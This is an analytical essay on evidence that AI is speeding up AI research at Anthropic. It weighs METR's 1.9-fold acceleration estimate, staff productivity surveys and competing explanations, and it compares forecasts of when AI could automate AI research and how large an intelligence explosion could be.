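The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index combines easy and hard benchmarks, so it puts models from different years on one scale, even after the best models have mastered the easy benchmarks.

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

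In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), who redrew the graph, puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues found that, across past models, a rise of 6.5 points on Epoch's index went with about 2.7 times as much training compute. If Anthropic's version uses the same scale, doubling the slope took a year of progress from being equivalent to about ten times as much training compute to more than eighty times as much.

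The 95 per cent interval around the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It understates the uncertainty because it is based on a single set of choices about how to analyse the data, such as which models to include and when the old trend ended. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. The data may understate how fast Anthropic was improving before, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a worse guide. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that, according to METR, Anthropic's recent models may also fit the benchmarks too closely.

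### One jump or a faster pace?

Before METR's assessment, a sceptic could accept that Anthropic's scores had risen quickly and still deny that progress had sped up. The scores of Anthropic's released models roughly fit a single jump when Mythos, a new and larger family of models, arrived, with the same rate of improvement before and after. Such a jump might come from a one-time decision to build something bigger, in which case there would be no reason to expect another soon.

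Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, always doubted this reading but thinks it was fair until METR added the internal models. With those models included, scores keep climbing steeply after Mythos, and the estimated acceleration rises to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

But the internal models don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which would still be a substantial acceleration, also matches the data well. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay suspects that each pair consists of different versions of the same pretrained model. If so, METR had fewer independent data points than appear on the graph.

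METR's data count more directly against Naam, who gave the absence of any sign of acceleration as one reason for doubting an explosion in a September 2026 essay. Naam also said that better data could change this assessment, and METR published some less than six weeks later. The claim that there is no sign of acceleration no longer looks right for Anthropic and for tasks with checkable answers, unless the analysis that gave 1.1 is the best one.

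The data are weaker evidence against Naam's separate estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. In the growth model, a loop that weak would eventually make software progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as it would be without feedback. METR's central estimate is well above that. However, a sudden improvement in tools can make progress much faster for a year or so before new ideas become harder to find and progress slows again, and METR has only a year of data.

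### Did Anthropic only catch up with OpenAI?

After METR published its assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist gave the best alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. On Epoch's index, the pace of frontier progress had roughly doubled once before, in the second half of 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

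Separating the data by company shows that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show nothing similar that year. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in Epoch's ordinary index without any internal data. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, roughly a year apart. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to help from AI, because coding agents were too weak at the time. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause, when the same change in training methods could have arrived there later.

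METR's index scores can't settle this, because they measure the change in slope, not its cause. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, when nostalgebraist's explanation would apply. But it thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration that remained by October 2026.

A gain from a new training method should wear off, which is one way to tell the explanations apart. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted such a slowdown in a different measure, time horizons, whose growth had risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. Growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, according to the post, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies could no longer expand it so fast. By METR's November update, time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year. Help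 from AI could be sustaining that pace, or companies may have had more room than expected to expand reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's progress also tests the theory that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents heavily too, so if the theory is right, the company's progress should have sped up for a second time. On nostalgebraist's reading of the public index, it hasn't. This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are counted, and METR had those only for Anthropic. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers together can't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up on its own.

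### What else could have caused it

Anthropic's computing power has grown enormously, but this growth could explain the steeper slope only if it had sped up. Compute was already growing before October 2025, and if a company triples its training compute every year, the extra compute adds about the same number of points to the index each year. Bot Mutiny reports that METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

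Software progress must then have sped up by more than the total. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research assumes that a third of AI progress used to come from larger training runs and two-thirds from software. If total progress is now 1.9 times as fast and the contribution from larger training runs hasn't changed, software progress is (1.9 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67, or about 2.35, times as fast.

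METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It had no decisive evidence for this, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. Outsiders cannot see how METR arrived at the figure. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had the reasons redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

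If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, the overall speed-up from AI is smaller than METR's "twice as fast". The overall speed-up compares progress with what it would have been without AI's help, while METR's figure compares it with the old pace. AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the estimate of 1.9. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This assumes that AI gave little help before October 2025.

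METR's conclusion about compute applies to training runs, but companies also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. If AI doubled what researchers could do and Anthropic doubled its experimental compute to match, both AI and the added compute would have contributed to the faster progress.

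Tadepalli uses the formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, AI's direct help accounts for 55 per cent of their combined effect. Taking 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and the overall speed-up falls from about 1.6 to about 1.3.

Tadepalli infers the number of extra chips from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's records. Chips are scarce and every other part of the business wants them, so the company may have added fewer than Tadepalli assumes. Which figure is more useful also depends on what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, it would not have made the resulting progress without AI, and METR's higher figure is the better guide to how much sooner human-level AI might arrive. Tadepalli's lower figure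 is more relevant to a software intelligence explosion, which has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Three months earlier, in its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to show further improvement.

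The factor of 2 matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it if the company sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if automation of AI R&D is a plausible cause.

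METR read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report pointed to progress 1.97 times as fast. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as about 2 than as less than 2.

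METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the larger assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

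METR's range is too wide to reliably distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. The August wording was defensible as a statement of the central estimate, but a reader of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was clearly below its threshold, when the company privately thought it might be above it.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's best-known figure comes from the survey in which the median member of its research teams reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is a case against taking this at face value. Greenblatt, who wrote it, points out that "four times as productive" could mean several things:

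- Staff would be equally happy to give up AI and do everything, including meetings, reading and thinking, at four times the speed.
- They would be equally happy to give up AI and have four times as many colleagues of similar skill.
- Last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

A fourfold gain in the first sense is worth far more than one in the second, because a larger team has to divide up the work and keep everyone informed. A fourfold gain in the third sense can be true while AI adds little, if last week's tasks were not worth much. Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it worded the question or how long people thought about their answers. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the gain in the first sense was about 1.55 times, and he believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4.

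Greenblatt also converts these figures into overall progress, in two steps. Software progress rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55, and software supplies two-thirds of AI progress:

overall speed-up = 2/3 × (researcher uplift)^0.55 + 1/3

Kwa's worked example stopped after the first step. Adding the second step lowers the result from about 1.8 to 1.5. The table shows the formula's results at several levels of researcher uplift, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

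| Researcher uplift | Source of the figure | Software progress | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | Kwa's worked example | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | Needed to double overall progress | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 | Highest staff estimates, October 2026 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Anthropic had said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be an uplift of about 40 if it meant the survey figure. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 5.3 is enough. But he acknowledges that the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and at 0.3 the required uplift rises to about 21.

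Cotra starts from METR's result and estimates the uplift in researchers' productivity that would produce it. She reckons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, software progress must be two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight, the required uplift is the square of the software speed-up, so researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, and she puts it at perhaps tenfold by now. She notes that this is close to the figure of about 12 in informal polls of Anthropic's staff.

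The agreement between the polls and Cotra's figure of ten is weaker evidence than it looks. EconoTimes reports that METR gave the polls little weight because staff had answered them on Slack without much thought. Cotra's figure also depends on AI having caused about a full doubling of the pace of progress. If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the uplift required by Greenblatt's formula is only about 3, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That is at the top of the range of 1.5 to 3 suggested by the evidence from code, which dates from earlier in the year, when the models were weaker. Staff who say 12 may also be overestimating, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

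Reported gains have still risen quickly. According to a LessWrong thread by wunan, an earlier Anthropic system card gave a median factor of 2 for the heaviest users. If people exaggerate by about the same factor each time, the rise is informative even though the size of the reported gains isn't. But different groups answered different questions, so the rise is weak evidence.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected to an earlier survey because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up AI R&D substantially before automating all of it. It agreed that the model being assessed posed very little risk, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

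Greenblatt's low estimate has also held up badly. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which is about what an uplift of 1.55 implies. METR's findings suggest a larger effect, unless most of the acceleration has some other cause.

### Higher scores and better research

AECI measures performance on tasks whose answers a computer or a person can mark as right or wrong. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that developers train their models on this kind of task. Scores could therefore rise twice as fast while the models improve much more slowly at the parts of research that nobody can mark automatically.

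Salvaggio cites a study that gave AI agents the research questions from researchers' unpublished submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design and run their own experiments, and the researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but did badly at deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising that an approach had failed.

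AI models can improve at a research task much more than research itself speeds up. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Nobody thinks that Anthropic's research sped up by a similar factor over those eleven months. METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might come soon.

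The scores could also understate progress, because Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for its models, as METR acknowledges. Kinniment and colleagues had the same problem with METR's own tests two weeks later.

METR says that the evidence it found most informative went beyond the index, but Anthropic redacted most of it. The company said it withheld confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR reported seeing no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't examine the analysis behind that. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible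 interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

### The company's interest

The assessment came out about two weeks before the planned date of Anthropic's share sale. According to Salvaggio, the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the sale. Evidence that its models are improving ever faster would please investors. Tom's Hardware raised a similar concern in June, when Anthropic published unaudited figures about its use of Claude days after filing to go public.

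Outside scrutiny partly addresses this. Salvaggio describes the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic, but METR took no payment for it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR is funded by donations and accepts only access and free use of models from the companies it studies. METR also had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic also had an incentive to report less acceleration, because crossing its own threshold would be unwelcome while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down. Its public statement in August made the acceleration look smaller than its private estimate did.

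METR could not remove Anthropic's control over what METR saw and could publish. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities research. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

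Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena the full assessment from Anthropic. Legislators could then ask independent experts whether the redacted evidence supports the 80 per cent figure, without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

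## How soon would human-level AI arrive, and how far would the loop run?

How much sooner human-level AI arrives with AI's help depends on how the pace of progress changes and how much progress is still needed.

Suppose that human-level AI is six years away at the old pace. If AI permanently doubles the pace, the wait falls to three years. If the pace starts at double and doubles again every year, the wait falls to about 1.6 years, because t years then bring as much progress as 2 × (2^t − 1)/ln 2 years at the old pace. The last column of the table covers a one-off tool, whose extra speed halves every year as researchers use up the easier ideas.

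| Years left at the old pace | Wait if the pace doubles and stays there | Wait if the pace starts at double and doubles every year | Wait if the pace starts at double and the extra speed halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 18.6 |

All three cases start at the same speed, so measuring today's pace can't show which one applies. If the pace keeps doubling, human-level AI would arrive within about three years, whether 2 or 20 years of ordinary progress remain, but if the pace is constant, the date depends on how much progress remains. A one-off tool saves at most about a year and five months.

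Assuming a doubled pace is also generous, because METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic includes causes other than AI. If AI alone multiplies the pace by a constant 1.6, six years shrink to 3.75, and if it multiplies the pace by 1.3, they shrink to 4.6.

How far AI is from human level is even less certain than how fast it is improving. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) bases its forecast on a model with eight parameters. A more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has 33. One of those 33 controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and METR notes that changing it could move the model's forecast for when AI takes over coding from 2028 to 2049.

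### How big an explosion could be

Once AI did all the research, progress would speed up even if r, the returns to research effort, were too low for an explosion. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* suggests that software would then improve about 3.3 times as fast as before, provided compute kept growing. Part of the gain comes from running more and better AI researchers as the stock of chips grows, which expands the workforce faster than hiring people does. The rest comes from feedback that raises the pace of progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating. If software and compute each supply half of AI progress, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

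To estimate the size of an actual explosion, Davidson and Houlden built the simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts when a laboratory replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the person but thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the laboratory gets no more chips. The simulation runs many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

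| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| How many times the pace doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

One estimate of the initial speed-up comes from a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that overall progress would go between 2 and 20 times as fast. Their average guess was 5, which implies that software progress alone would go about 10 times as fast. The growth model gives 15 for software, because having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Limited chips keep both gains far below 30, and duplicated work reduces the first one further.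 Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

Estimating how far software can improve before reaching its limits involves the most guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to do all AI research will need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of 100. They then guess how much more efficiently than the brain a system could learn. For example, a brain gets very little data for its size, so more data might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Better teaching material might multiply that gain by another 3 to 300.

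Multiplying several such guesses and trimming the top end leaves room for 6 to 16 tenfold gains in efficiency. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so these gains equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. The simulation lowers r steadily as software improves, so that r reaches zero at the limit.

In about 60 per cent of runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 40 per cent, at least three years happen within four months. In about 20 per cent, at least ten years happen within one year. A year of progress here means a year of combined gains from software and compute at the recent pace. Because the laboratory gets no more chips, three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software progress. About three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a much stronger reasoning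 model.

Of the four inputs, r affects the three-year result most. Suppose the initial speed-up is 8, the last input is at its median and the limits are too far away to matter. If r is 1, software keeps improving at 8 times its old pace, which gives four years of overall progress in one year. If r is 0.6, the first year brings only about 1.6 years of progress, and even an initial speed-up of 32 raises that only to about 2.7. If r is 2.4, an initial speed-up of 2 is enough for more than three years of progress in some twelve-month period.

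Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent result largely reflects their chosen range for r, which puts it above 1 in about 58 per cent of runs. If Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute is right, every estimate of r falls below 1, and three years of progress in one year is much less likely. The ten-year result also depends on the range chosen for the limits, which puts them less than ten years of progress away in 40 per cent of runs.

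Adding the time needed to retrain models hardly changes the results. In a version where AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 32 per cent, but that version also uses more favourable values for r and the limits. Forethought calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The calculation also leaves out any pauses to check that the new systems are safe.

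Others expect the loop to stop much sooner. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Ho's best guess is that software already improves tenfold every year.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

Davidson and Houlden don't say when AI will take over the research, but the AI Futures Project has tried to date it. In April 2025 its members published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that Lambert criticised. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of any person, during 2027. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. According to Forethought, they estimated that research would go 5 times as fast once AI could code as well as the best engineers, and 417 times as fast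 with large numbers of fast AI researchers as good as the best people.

So far, measured progress has been slower than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on their quantitative measures was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. The scenario was also roughly right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind the best American ones. But China does not seem to have brought its AI companies together into one national project, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026.

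In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted a new way to predict when AI will automate coding in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They define this as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding tasks, assuming that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles at regular intervals.

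Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI already made engineers twice as fast in August, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that a speed-up of 20 would mean coding was automated. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be automated in May 2028. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date would be May 2029. If it already made them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, and the gain doubled every three and a half months, the date would be May 2027.

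The group got similar dates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

Its forecast changed abruptly after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been less than 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model. In August, AI's help with research had been further behind the scenario than most other measures.

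Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now think that AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, previously gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, a demanding version of human-level AI, will arrive before 2028.

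Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model in which AI's contribution reaches 1.7 by November 2026, the median arrival date is February 2027. If they also require a contribution of 1.2 in May 2026, the date is later, because AI's contribution rises faster in most of those runs than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

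These dates depend heavily on METR's estimate, which was the biggest single reason given for revising them. METR itself called the estimate highly uncertain. It moved the forecast by more than a year, and a new estimate could move it back just as easily.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI is helping much less than this. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI put a similar choice to its own researchers, the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers that, compared with GPT-5.2, the newer models make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the full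 effect of AI must be larger, though Tadepalli expects the difference to be modest. At 1.1 times the old pace, six years of progress would still take about five and a half years.

Mowshowitz's forecast falls between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance that an AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

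The record of past forecasts is a reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is good evidence that recent progress was faster than most people expected, but it is little evidence about whether progress will accelerate on its own.

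The AI Futures Project's model can also be used to estimate how much a short pause would delay dangerous capabilities. At the end of November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the AI Futures model slightly understates the delay. The effect is small because research continues during the pause, so when training starts, the company can use methods improved by six more weeks of research.

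Waiting before using each new model for AI R&D slows the loop itself. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days each time would postpone full automation of AI R&D by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a model that recently failed to predict a large change in the pace of progress, so the comparison between the two kinds of delay is probably more reliable than the individual figures.

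### From AI research to everything else

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI able to do AI research will soon produce AI that can do nearly everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the move from the first to the second will be slow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to score better and better without becoming much more useful outside it.

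Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job step by step. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for instance, can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

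One reply is that automated researchers could invent methods that learn from far fewer examples. Reed answers that this doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. Another reply is that AI could practise in simulations, but researchers who had never seen the real task couldn't tell whether their simulation was any good. Even in programming, software project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. No simulation can reveal what customers want from a product before anyone has offered it to them.

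Reed also considers systems that keep learning on the job, as people do. He doubts that a laboratory could perfect such a system in private and release it only when it could pick up any skill quickly, because the laboratory probably couldn't tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test it on. In his view, AI would become generally capable only as fast as companies put it to work across the economy.

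People who expect skill at AI research to transfer think that better automated researchers would build better general systems. Mowshowitz, for example, expects an AI that can take over AI research to lead quickly to one that can do all digital work. Davidson and Houlden's comparison with the brain suggests how that could happen. People learn a new job from months or years of practice rather than millions of examples, so learning can clearly be much more efficient than it is in current models. If automated researchers achieved that efficiency, a model might need only about as much practice at a job as a person does, and what one copy learned could be passed on to all the others.

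That would still require some practice in the real world, so Reed's argument is strong against predictions that superintelligence will emerge from an isolated data centre within weeks. It is weaker against predictions of a delay of only a year or two, because AI companies already have customers in many professions and could learn from their work. Lifland partly accepts the point about data, and guessed in the August update that modelling data separately would lengthen the group's timelines "a bit".

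Tests of current models give each side some support. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check are around 20 times as long as on METR's tests. The author had expected them to be about 4 times as long. This fits Reed's argument about practice.

But Redwood Research estimates that time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are a third to a half of those on METR's tests, and it did not find the gap growing rapidly. Naam found a far larger gap between forecasts and companies' internal data. If Redwood is right, models are improving at ordinary work as well as on tests, though from a lower starting point.

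Language models also show early signs of progress in research judgement. In the August update, Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. But the test used problems with checkable answers, so it can't show whether the skill extends to problems without them.

As Tadepalli points out, METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't help here either, because it covers only progress towards automating AI research. If someone already believed that the need for real-world data would delay the later steps, faster research at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their mind.

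Even if Reed is right, the delay might not be long. He credits an earlier version of his argument to writers including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought an intelligence explosion would need AI systems at work throughout the economy. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.
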